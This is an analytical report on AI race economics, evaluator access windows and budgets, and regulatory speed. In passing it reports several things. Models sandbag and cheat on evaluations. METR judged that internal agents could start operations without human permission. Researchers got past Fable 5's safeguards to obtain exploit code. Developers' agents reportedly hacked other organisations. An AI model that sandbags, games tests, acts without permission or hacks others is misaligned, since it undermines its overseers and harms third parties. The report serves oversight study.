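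A mandatory safety share loses some of its effect because developers respond by speeding up. In Gan's model, requiring every developer to put 25 per cent of its compute into safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 53.6 per cent. But because better safety makes speed less dangerous, each developer also raises its capability research from half of its compute to 75 per cent, which leaves nothing for customers. By the paper's equations, the chance of catastrophe would have fallen to about 46 per cent if capability research had stayed at half. The extra research also shortens the takeoff period from 18 months to just under 16. A safety mandate that doesn't address speed could therefore widen the oversight gap.

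### How many months money saves

Gan does not consider what happens when financing becomes easier or harder, so this report calculates the two cases below from the paper's equations.

Dividing the capability equation by φ(F) and adding up over the whole period gives the total research that a developer has to do. Call this W. It depends only on the technology, so it is the same for rich and poor developers:

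W = (xK₀)^ε × (e^(γT) − 1) ÷ γ

where T is the length of the period and γ = εg is the growth rate of research capacity. Compute doubles every six months and ε is one half, so research capacity doubles every 12 months and e^(γT) is the same as 2^(T/12). At full speed T is 18, and the bracket comes to 2^1.5 − 1 = 1.828.

Now let investors give the developer twice as much compute at the start. It still puts half into research, and its compute still doubles every six months. The first term rises by a factor of √2, or 1.414, so the bracket has to shrink by the same factor:

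2^(T/12) − 1 = 1.828 ÷ 1.414 = 1.293

T = 12 × log₂(2.293) ≈ 14.4 months

In the other case, the developer starts with the original amount, but money is tighter and its compute doubles only every 12 months. Research capacity then doubles every 24 months. Since γ is half as large, the bracket must be half as large too:

2^(T/24) − 1 = 1.828 ÷ 2 = 0.914

T = 24 × log₂(1.914) ≈ 22.5 months

Doubling the initial compute therefore saves 3.6 months, and slowing its growth adds 4.5 months. If overseers keep to their original dates, the oversight gap widens by the time saved or narrows by the time added. Money also has diminishing returns, since a second doubling would save only another 3.1 months.

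Even so, gaining 3.6 months helps in a race. If only one of three developers doubles its compute, its chance of winning rises from 33 to about 40 per cent. Its rivals have the same reason to raise money. Once all three have doubled their compute, each has a one-in-three chance again, and they all arrive 3.6 months sooner with less safety knowledge.

These figures are illustrative, because the milestones, the 18 months and the chance of catastrophe are judgements, and nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. Gan also takes the growth of compute as given. The model has no investors, so a developer's funding doesn't depend on whether it pulls ahead or disappoints. Developers in the model also don't consider revenue from customers when making decisions. The calculation for the two financing cases assumes that developers keep putting exactly half of their compute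 into research, which they might not do.

### When rivals can watch each other

Each of Gan's developers chooses its research share once and keeps to it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any time and react to each other. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or of public institutions, advances at a steady pace below the firms' top speed. If the more advanced firm passes the threshold, in effect outrunning oversight, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits.

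Whether the firms race depends on how dangerous racing is. Let v be the speed of the safety threshold as a fraction of the firms' top speed, α the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. If the hazard is below (1 − v)(α − β), the firms cannot keep to a safe pace, because either would gain by speeding up. If it is above (1 − v)α, they cannot both always go at full speed, because each would rather slow down for a while. Between the two values, both racing and restraint can last, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

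In one example, v is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, so the two values are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard is 0.9. Both firms would be better off if they kept pace with safety. But a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing ends up with about 1.5 per cent less than if it had raced too, which is enough to keep the race going.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. The longer a firm can develop a model in secret, the larger the lead it can build before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh find that, at intermediate levels of danger, firms can keep to a safe pace only if this period of secrecy is short. Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, found that information makes a race more dangerous. The results differ because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose their precautions once and cannot respond to each other. Real developers release models every few months and react to each other's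 releases, so Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that firms can respond seems more realistic.

They find that firms that care more about the distant future are more willing to slow down, at least when the danger grows the further they get ahead of safety, because the worst of it comes later. Investors who will accept a low return for many years could therefore encourage caution. In Gan's model, however, patience hardly matters while the prize still goes to whoever arrives early. Even with a discount rate of zero, a racing developer would accept a month's delay only if it lowered the hazard by at least 7.5 per cent, compared with 8.3 per cent before.

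### What investors expect

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that money already committed keeps the companies from slowing down. They cite an estimate by The Information, a technology news site, that Anthropic signed compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's commitments at roughly $800 billion, based on the document it filed in October before selling shares to the public.

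Payments that a developer still owes can give it a reason to hurry. Money it has already spent does not, because that money is gone whether the developer speeds up or slows down. Suppose a developer has to pay $30 billion a year for compute, earns $20 billion a year after its other costs, and has $40 billion in the bank. It can last four years without releasing a better model. If a rival releases one and takes half of its earnings, the money lasts only two years. The developer can still choose how to use its chips, and it could cover the payments by serving customers with its existing models, but only as long as customers do not prefer a rival's.

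Debt puts more pressure on a company than shares do, because lenders expect payment on fixed dates and shareholders can wait. The companies that build data centres owe most of the debt. *Investors Turn on Data Center Builders* (Weber, Sriram and Renbarger, October 2026) reported that rising interest rates were hurting heavily indebted companies such as CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips. *Banks are pulling back* (Mills, 2026) reported that banks were also becoming less interested in AI debt and doubted that all the spending could pay off. Tighter credit could slow developers by leaving them with less compute, but it could also give companies already in debt more reason to bring in revenue quickly.

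Share prices add another kind of pressure, because they depend on what investors expect. Optimism about AI was the main reason stock markets rose over the previous year, according to AFP's *Slow the AI race?* (2026). In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI expressed support. Assets linked to OpenAI then fell by 7 per cent on one online trading platform, and those linked to Anthropic fell by 2.8 per cent, according to 张's *三巨头支持“放缓”、OpenAI推迟IPO！社区热议*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The article also quotes the CNBC journalist Deirdre Bosa, who said that the companies' valuations are based on the expectation of rapid progress and that a slowdown would be very hard to sell to public shareholders.

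These were small falls on a single platform, so they are weak evidence that investors would punish a real slowdown. Hornstein, in *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers*, wrote that it was unclear how the pledges would affect the two companies' plans to sell shares, though some of their customers were already uneasy. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would not go public in 2026 because doing so would be unwise given the state of AI safety. Some traders suspected a financial motive for the call to slow down, since a company that wants to spend less on data centres would rather cite caution than a shortage of money.

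In its filing, Anthropic warns investors that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. In Mowshowitz's reading, the core of the company's business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if that fails. Companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable risk, so the warning is not a forecast. Still, investors who buy the shares will be paying for a plan that depends on speed after being warned that safety measures might not keep up.

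### Can rich developers afford to wait?

A rich developer could use its money to be careful. It can pay its staff and its bills while it holds back a model, and it can do more safety research without doing less of anything else. In Gan's racing model, a developer with twice the usual compute that does only the usual amount of capability research needs 25 per cent of its compute for that research instead of 50. It can then raise its safety share from 5 to 30 per cent without reducing the customers' share. It still arrives in 18 months, but the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 42 per cent, by a calculation from Gan's equations. The risk may fall further, since the model uses only the share of compute that goes into safety and not the amount.

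Growing compute also makes it easier to start late. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a single developer with no rivals. If its compute quadruples every year, a developer that waits a year can follow the original path with one eighth of its compute instead of one half. In the most cautious plan, it spends that first year entirely on safety research. It then develops at the usual pace, puts all its spare compute into safety, and finishes after 30 months instead of 18. The chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent, even if safety research is only 69 per cent as productive as the paper's main scenario assumes, but customers get nothing for those 30 months. Customers lose less under another plan, in which the developer spends seven and a half months on safety research alone. If safety research is as productive as the main scenario assumes, they lose 4.1 per cent of the value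 they would have received over five years.

Anthropic could apparently afford the cheaper plan. Mowshowitz reports that it had $131 billion on hand. In the third quarter of 2026 it was spending about $40 billion a year on compute, and this had been growing fourfold a year. If that growth continued and the company had no revenue, seven and a half months of compute would cost about $40 billion. The full $131 billion would last about 15 months, or half the length of the most cautious plan. This rough calculation leaves out salaries and every other cost, and it assumes that customers would come back afterwards.

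However, money can speed up the growth of safety knowledge only so much. In Gan's main scenario, the developer has to make its final model about 57 times less dangerous to keep the monthly hazard below a fixed limit, which would take at least 17 months even if it used all of its compute for safety research. Raising safety research's share of compute from 5 to 100 per cent makes learning only 2.7 times as fast, because some of the learning comes from experience and the rest has diminishing returns. If safety research were less than 57 per cent as productive as assumed, no plan could meet the limit within 30 months.

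The source of the safety compute also matters. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), another of Gan's papers, considers whether it should come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from capability research slows the frontier. If it comes from customers instead, the developer's models may be safer, but the developer reaches each capability as soon as before and overseers get no extra time.

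Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. Giving each firm more resources always brings powerful AI sooner, but whether it makes a catastrophe more or less likely depends on the number of firms. With only a few, extra resources may improve safety because each firm can spend more on both, according to a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the authors work. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though they expect to end up worse off, because a firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe and may as well try to win.

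Wealth therefore does permit a developer to be cautious, but that does not reliably predict what several rich developers will do while they compete for the same customers. Citing wealth as a reason to expect caution also confuses safety with oversight, since in this last model more money brings powerful AI sooner even when it makes a catastrophe less likely.

Anthropic's plans are consistent with this. According to Mowshowitz's account of its filing, the company will let outside evaluators work inside it whatever its rivals do, but it will slow down only if the whole industry does. Hosting evaluators does little to weaken its competitive position, while a delay could lose it the lead.

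## How much time and money evaluators have

Evaluators with access to a developer's model still need enough time with it, staff who know how to test it, and computing power to run the tests. Governments fund their own testing institutes, and developers pay some independent evaluators.

### What an outside evaluation involves

At the start of an evaluation, the evaluators sign a non-disclosure agreement and the developer sets up accounts and security controls. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company gives evaluators an early version of the model, or checkpoint, and provides a version with fewer safeguards if the tests require one. Without that second version, evaluators can't easily tell whether a model lacks a dangerous ability or declines to use it. Some evaluators can also read the model's chain of thought, the working it writes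 before it answers, which helps them notice when it deliberately does badly on a test (sandbagging).

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three levels. At the lowest, AL1, evaluators can question the model and see its answers, but they learn little about how the developer built it. At AL2, they can also see some of its internal workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word, and can train it further on their own data. At AL3, they have full access to its internal calculations, along with material such as the developer's own test reports. Access to a model without safety training still counts only as AL1, even if evaluators can see its full chain of thought.

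Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 access for minor updates, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 for the largest advances or when the decision to release depends on the results. With deeper access, evaluators can find abilities they would miss by only asking the model questions, because they can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Deeper access also makes trade secrets more likely to leak, so developers need safeguards, which take up staff time. Standard terms would save both sides some negotiating time.

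Next, the evaluators prepare their tests. They need a set of tasks, a way to score them, and software that lets the model use tools such as a web browser. An existing set of tasks may be ready within days, but a new one takes much longer. In February 2025, Scale AI agreed to develop tests with the US government's testing centre. The first test, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, appeared 20 months later, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). That time included choosing a subject and having experts select and review the questions.

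In January 2026, the independent evaluator Apollo Research received a first checkpoint of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before the model's release. It gave no formal assessment because developing the necessary experiments would have taken too long.

The evaluators then try to draw out the model's full ability, a process they call elicitation. They vary the instructions, the tools and the computing power the model may use on each task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran frontier models with large computing budgets on tasks in cybersecurity, software engineering, mathematics and other fields. It found that tests with a fixed budget can systematically underestimate what models can do. It also found that newer models gained more from a larger budget than older ones did on cybersecurity tasks.

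Repeated attempts show why elicitation costs money. If a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt, the chance of seeing at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model breaks into a test network in 2 per cent of attempts, an evaluator has an 18 per cent chance of seeing it succeed at least once in ten attempts and an 87 per cent chance in 100. The attempts can run at the same time, so an evaluator with enough money can make all 100 in about the time one takes.

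Evaluators also have to read the results. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, notes that they comb through hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to check whether it solved a problem by trying every possibility, or failed because the question was faulty. More readers can finish sooner, and AI models can help them, but someone still has to judge the difficult cases.

Finally, the evaluators write a report, which the developer may have to approve. OpenAI's contracts require its written approval before evaluators publish research based on their work for the company. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR (2026) published in June about one of its models.

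Money can shorten some steps much more than others. Suppose an evaluation takes 20 working days: three to arrange access, five to prepare the tests, five to run them, five to read the results and two for the developer's review. Five times as much money might cut running the tests and reading the results to one day each, for a total of 12 days. Even an unlimited budget could not bring the total below ten days unless the other steps also became faster. An evaluator with steady funding can prepare many of the tests before it gets access, so money that arrives a year early is worth more than the same amount during the access window.

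### How long evaluators have with a model

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shortened its safety testing. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarises the report, which said GPT-4 was tested for six months but testers had only days for the new o3 model. People involved said the testing had become less thorough and lacked resources. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, one tester called the change reckless and said "this is when we should be more cautious, not less".

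The report also criticised OpenAI's testing. The company had promised to check whether its models could help with misuse such as making biological weapons, including by training them further for that purpose. But it had reportedly done so only with older, less capable models. A former technical employee thought it was bad practice to test checkpoints before development had finished.

OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also pointed out that no standard required it to train models further for these tests.

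Published access windows allow a partial check. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects them from developers' system cards (the safety documents published with a release) and evaluators' reports, with an AI model's help and some spot checks. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an exercise that did not depend on a release, and its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* reports that METR ran another later that year.

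| Model and release date | Evaluator | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Testers in general | Six months, according to the Financial Times |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Outside groups | "A number of weeks" |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Outside testers | About two and a half months before release (inferred) |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days (12 for the smaller o1-mini) |
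| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of work, starting four weeks before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI and Apollo | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
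| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| Internal models of four developers, February–March 2026 | METR | Four weeks |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio (biological risks) | 8 days |
| Second METR risk exercise, 2026 | METR | Between August and October |

The figures in the table may not be typical, because many developers publish no duration. Some entries count days of access and others count days of work. The GPT-4 figure is the least certain, because OpenAI began recruiting outside experts seven months before release but never stated how long they had the model.

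The Financial Times's figure of "days" cannot have applied to everyone, since METR had at least 15 days with o3. Testing periods also did not shrink steadily. METR had about a week with each of two models in February 2025 and three weeks with GPT-5 that summer, while AISI's time fell from eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 to three working days with its successor. The clearest change is the drop from months to days or weeks in 2024.

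Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks. Most recent models had less time than that between evaluators' first access and release. Only GPT-5 clearly had enough, and METR spent three of the four weeks on its evaluation. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find obvious problems but lack time to design new tests or repeat failed ones.

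### Why the windows are short

The record gives little support to the idea that more funding directly shortens evaluators' access windows, though there are too few cases to rule it out. Access windows had already shrunk from months to days by September 2024, before OpenAI's $40 billion funding round in March 2025, and METR had more time with GPT-5 after that round than with GPT-4.5 before it. Anthropic gave evaluators about a week in February 2025 and still gave them about that long after it raised $13 billion in September.

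Frequent releases explain more of why evaluators get so little time. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only 73 days after Opus 4.5, so it could not have given outsiders six months with each model in turn without delaying the next. An evaluator may also need less time for a small update than for a new kind of model. METR had 12 days with o1-mini, 7 with GPT-4.5, and three weeks each with o3 and GPT-5, a total of almost nine weeks in the year to August 2025.

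But evaluators can do less with nine weeks spread over four models than with nine weeks on one. They can reuse their software, but they have to repeat the elicitation for each model, and a difficult experiment may take longer than the time they have with any of them. Money may also be part of the reason for frequent releases, although the Financial Times's sources blamed competition with Google, Meta and xAI.

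Automation supports part of OpenAI's explanation. METR (2026) has released Hawk, a platform for running evaluations at very large scale, and at least one government unit uses it. AISI has built a tool that stops a test once the results are precise or stable enough, which leaves more computing power for uncertain cases. But AISI's *Optimal stopping* also explains that tests of models' true capabilities are becoming longer and more expensive, while rapid releases leave less time for them. Automation can save time on routine tests and still not make up for the added length and expense of these tests or the shorter time available for them.

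The best clue to what limits evaluators' access is METR's exercise in early 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test their most capable internal models over four weeks and gave it information about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small operations without human permission, but could not have made them very hard to stop.

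Some of the richest developers in the world gave METR this time when no product launch depended on it. That suggests release schedules limit evaluators more than developers' wealth does. The arrangement was still voluntary: a company could have withdrawn without METR disclosing it, and all four could redact information about themselves. METR also admits it left out some unflattering claims, partly to preserve its working relationships, though it considered them neither solid enough nor important enough to its conclusions.

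OpenAI offers to pay all its outside evaluators, either in fees or in free use of its models, though some decline. The company says payment never depends on the results, but an evaluator that relies on this income may still worry about losing future work.

### Public budgets

The US government's testing centre belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and took its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in autumn 2026.

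CAISI had about $15 million for 2026, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. IFP estimated that the centre needed up to $84 million a year to do everything the government assigned it in the AI Action Plan. That included $24.6 million to develop tests and standards, and $13.7 million to monitor AI progress and run evaluations. A version that ran only basic evaluations would cost $26 million. IFP wants a larger centre, so it is not neutral, but it consulted evaluation organisations and compared its figures with staffing at similar bodies.

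The UK already spends roughly as much as IFP recommends. Its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave AISI £66 million for 2025/26 and plans £60 million for each of the following four years (DSIT, 2025). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July 2026 that AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported a funding gap of about eightfold, mainly because its comparison leaves out the loan. The gap is wider as a share of total government spending, and IFP calculates that the US would have to spend about $850 million a year to match the UK on that measure.

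American politicians have proposed several increases:

- The administration asked Congress to raise the centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million for the financial year that began in October 2026, as Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, explain.
- A House bill to give the centre a permanent legal basis would authorise $20 million, the most that the chamber's procedural rules allowed. The House Science Committee advanced it in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).
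- A wider draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million. One of its drafters, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs close to that amount every year, FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports.

Authorising money only permits Congress to spend it, and a separate appropriations law has to provide it. In early December Congress had not settled spending for the financial year, and temporary funding was due to expire on the 11th, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. The administration had prepared its request before Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were released and showed a large jump in hacking ability. The extra money had not arrived by December, months after both releases.

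More money would not solve all the centre's problems, because several result from political decisions. Some of these would have cost nothing to avoid. In April the White House removed the centre's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. His replacement resigned within months, and the head of NIST has been filling in since. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. Neither the federal government nor the developers have to act on its findings.

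### Pay and computing power

Developers' wealth raises evaluators' costs because both groups hire from the same small pool of researchers. IFP budgets a salary of $195,200 for a technical expert, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale (GS-15). Benefits and other costs bring the total to about $350,000 a year per person, so $15 million would pay for about 43 people and nothing else.

Developers can offer researchers far more than the federal GS-15 pay limit, as Meta did in 2025. IFP says that CAISI would have to exceed that limit for senior researchers and team leaders, which special hiring rules allow.

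Some people accept lower pay because they care about the work. Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning models at OpenAI, became CAISI's head of AI safety, and Transformer describes the centre's technical staff as among the strongest in Washington. A small institute can hire a few such people, but it has more trouble filling whole teams when any member could earn much more at a developer.

Computing power may be an even greater problem. IFP sets aside 8 per cent of staff and overhead costs for it, or nearly $6 million of the $84 million. At list prices, this would buy about as much AI use as ten median OpenAI researchers would consume in a year at November's rate. AISI's finding that tests with small budgets miss capabilities suggests that this money will not go far. The institute wrote in a research briefing that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", as quoted in MLex's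 *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). Developers' demand also affects what evaluators pay. When the cost of renting AI chips rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026, an evaluator that rented its own chips on a fixed budget could rent almost a quarter less computing power.

Evaluators have far less money than the industry. The four largest hyperscalers spent more than $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, or about $95 million an hour. At that rate, they spent as much as CAISI's 2026 budget in less than ten minutes, and IFP's full $84 million in less than an hour. Anthropic's spending on compute is a fairer comparison, and it matched CAISI's annual budget every three to four hours.

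Testing a model costs far less than building one, so these ratios do not show how much evaluators need. Growth rates are more informative. DSIT describes AISI's flat budget to 2030 as enough to maintain current operations, while Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year and the best tests are becoming more expensive. A fixed budget will therefore buy less and less of the testing that matters. The missing $69 million in CAISI's budget is a small sum for the US government, which could raise it through general taxation or a levy on developers. As with the EU AI Office's staffing, the shortage is a political choice, even if the industry's wealth has made that choice more costly.

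### What more time and access cannot settle

Even a well-funded evaluator may be unable to answer its question. R&D World reported that in June 2026 METR had extensive access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but did not get a robust measure of its capabilities, because the result depended on how METR counted runs in which the model cheated.

Tests also become less informative as models improve. METR estimates the length of the software tasks a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Its set of 228 tasks included only five that would take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, so METR could not measure the strongest models precisely. With five tasks, one more success raises the score on them by 20 percentage points. Evaluators can run each task many times to reduce the role of luck, but they will still know little about how the model would do on other long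 tasks.

AISI had a similar problem in cybersecurity. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in one of AISI's test sets. A near-perfect score doesn't show how much more a model could do. IFP expects well-made tests to last many years before they need major updates, which looks optimistic for cybersecurity, where models have already outgrown some tests. Evaluators will probably have to keep paying for new ones.

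A longer window can also make the results less relevant, because developers often keep changing a model until shortly before release. Evaluators who start 20 business days early may test something noticeably different from what the public gets. If they wait for the final version, they may have only a few days. A developer can give them more time with the final version by delaying its release, but it loses sales in the meantime.

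Releasing a model in stages is a compromise. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company first offered GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners in June 2026, at the US government's request. A limited release can give evaluators more time with the finished model while few people are using it. It can also bring in some revenue, so the developer loses less by waiting.

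## How quickly governments act and how money affects them

Governments control the last two delays in the oversight gap, deciding and enforcing, and their speed varies widely. The European Union took more than five years from proposing its AI Act to being able to fine developers of general-purpose models. In June 2026 the US government forced a new model off the market three days after its launch.

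### How long rules take

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Duties for general-purpose models began a year later, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. During that year, developers had to notify it when they knew they were building one of the most advanced models, and its AI Office held technical discussions with them, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The office still prefers discussion and reserves its powers to fine developers or have models withdrawn for cases where discussion is not enough. It will not supervise models released before 2 August 2025 until August 2027, as The Star's *EU transparency rules for general-purpose AI take effect* (2025) reported, by which time OpenAI's o3 will be more than two years old.

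The EU has also postponed part of the Act. Rules for high-risk systems, such as recruitment tools, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the amending law, known as the AI Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The rules now start in December 2027 for stand-alone systems and in August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Postponing part of the law took the EU about eight months, compared with 39 months to make it. Frontier developers gained little directly because, as Lawfare pointed out, the delay does not affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models.

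California needed two attempts to enact an AI safety law. State senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. The legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener wrote a second bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

SB 53 took less than nine months from introduction to signature, but it does less than SB 1047, which failed. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, to hire outside auditors every year, and to hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm. SB 53 mainly requires them to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns.

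The US president can issue an executive order without waiting for a legislature. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking capabilities worried officials in Washington. Donald Trump planned to sign an order on 21 May, changed his mind that day, and signed a revised version on 2 June, about eight weeks after Mythos Preview appeared. An earlier draft gave the government 90 days with a model before its public release. The final order allows up to 30 days and makes few other substantive changes, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*.

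Under the order, the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together. The order creates no penalty for refusing and expressly rules out a licensing requirement. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues suggest in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that developers that refuse may still be at a disadvantage when seeking government contracts.

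The agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to design the review process. On 9 September, a coalition of advocacy groups was still asking the president to publish it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

Thirty calendar days contain 20 to 22 business days, so a developer that offered the full 30 days would just meet the EU code of practice's standard of 20 business days for most evaluations. A 90-day period would have been longer than the 73 days between the releases of Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. A developer releasing models at that rate would always have at least one under review, which helps to explain why companies might resist the longer period.

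The table compares these processes with the pace of development at one company, OpenAI. It counts the company's main models and leaves out smaller and specialised versions. Other developers released many more.

| Process | Dates | Length | OpenAI's main releases in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, proposal to entry into force | April 2021 – August 2024 | 39 months | 4 (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o) |
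| EU AI Act, entry into force to enforcement | August 2024 – August 2026 | 24 months | 9 (o1, GPT-4.5, o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6) |
| EU postponement of high-risk rules | November 2025 – July 2026 | 8 months | 4 (GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6) |
| California, SB 1047 introduced to SB 53 signed | February 2024 – September 2025 | 20 months | 5 (GPT-4o, o1, GPT-4.5, o3, GPT-5) |
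| US order, Mythos Preview to signature | April – June 2026 | 8 weeks | 1 (GPT-5.5) |

OpenAI released a main model about every ten months while the EU was writing the AI Act, and about every two and a half months while the EU was preparing to enforce it. Some of the later models were smaller steps, so capability may not have advanced four times as fast. Even so, a legislature that takes as long as before now has more new models to catch up with when it finishes.

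### When governments moved fast

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. The two share an underlying model, but Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted partners with fewer. Researchers at Amazon found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

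That Friday the government barred Anthropic from giving either model to any foreign national, including those living in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It then trained a new filter that stopped Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. CAISI, the government's testing centre, tried out the old and new safeguards. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 came back the next day, after 19 days offline.

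Before Fable 5 had returned, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. On 26 June OpenAI opened the model to around 20 organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. The public got access on 9 July, 13 days after the limited release.

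China had held back a chatbot three years earlier. Baidu, one of the country's largest internet companies, presented ERNIE Bot on 16 March 2023 but could offer it only to invited users until 31 August, five and a half months later. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, published draft rules for generative AI in April, and the final rules took effect on 15 August. They require a security assessment before the public launch of any service that could influence public opinion. Baidu and several rivals opened their chatbots to the public about two weeks after the rules took effect, so most of the wait was for the rules, which China wrote in about four months. Unlike the US government in 2026, China wanted to control political content as well as reduce other risks.

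The EU has acted faster since gaining its enforcement powers than its legislative record would suggest. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that by 26 August 2026, 24 days after the powers took effect, the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the US, Europe and Asia. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that by October the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked other organisations, although lawyers disagreed about how far the AI Act reaches. Faisal (2026) wrote in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* that formal cases could open in December or January. That would be at least five months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

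### What made speed possible and what it cost

The fastest governments used powers they already had. The US has not published its order to Anthropic, but the legal basis was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. That law lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department has often used this power to stop chips from going to specific customers in China. It had never used it so broadly, against every foreign national in the world, but it needed no vote or public consultation to do so. The AI Office had also spent a year preparing to use its new powers.

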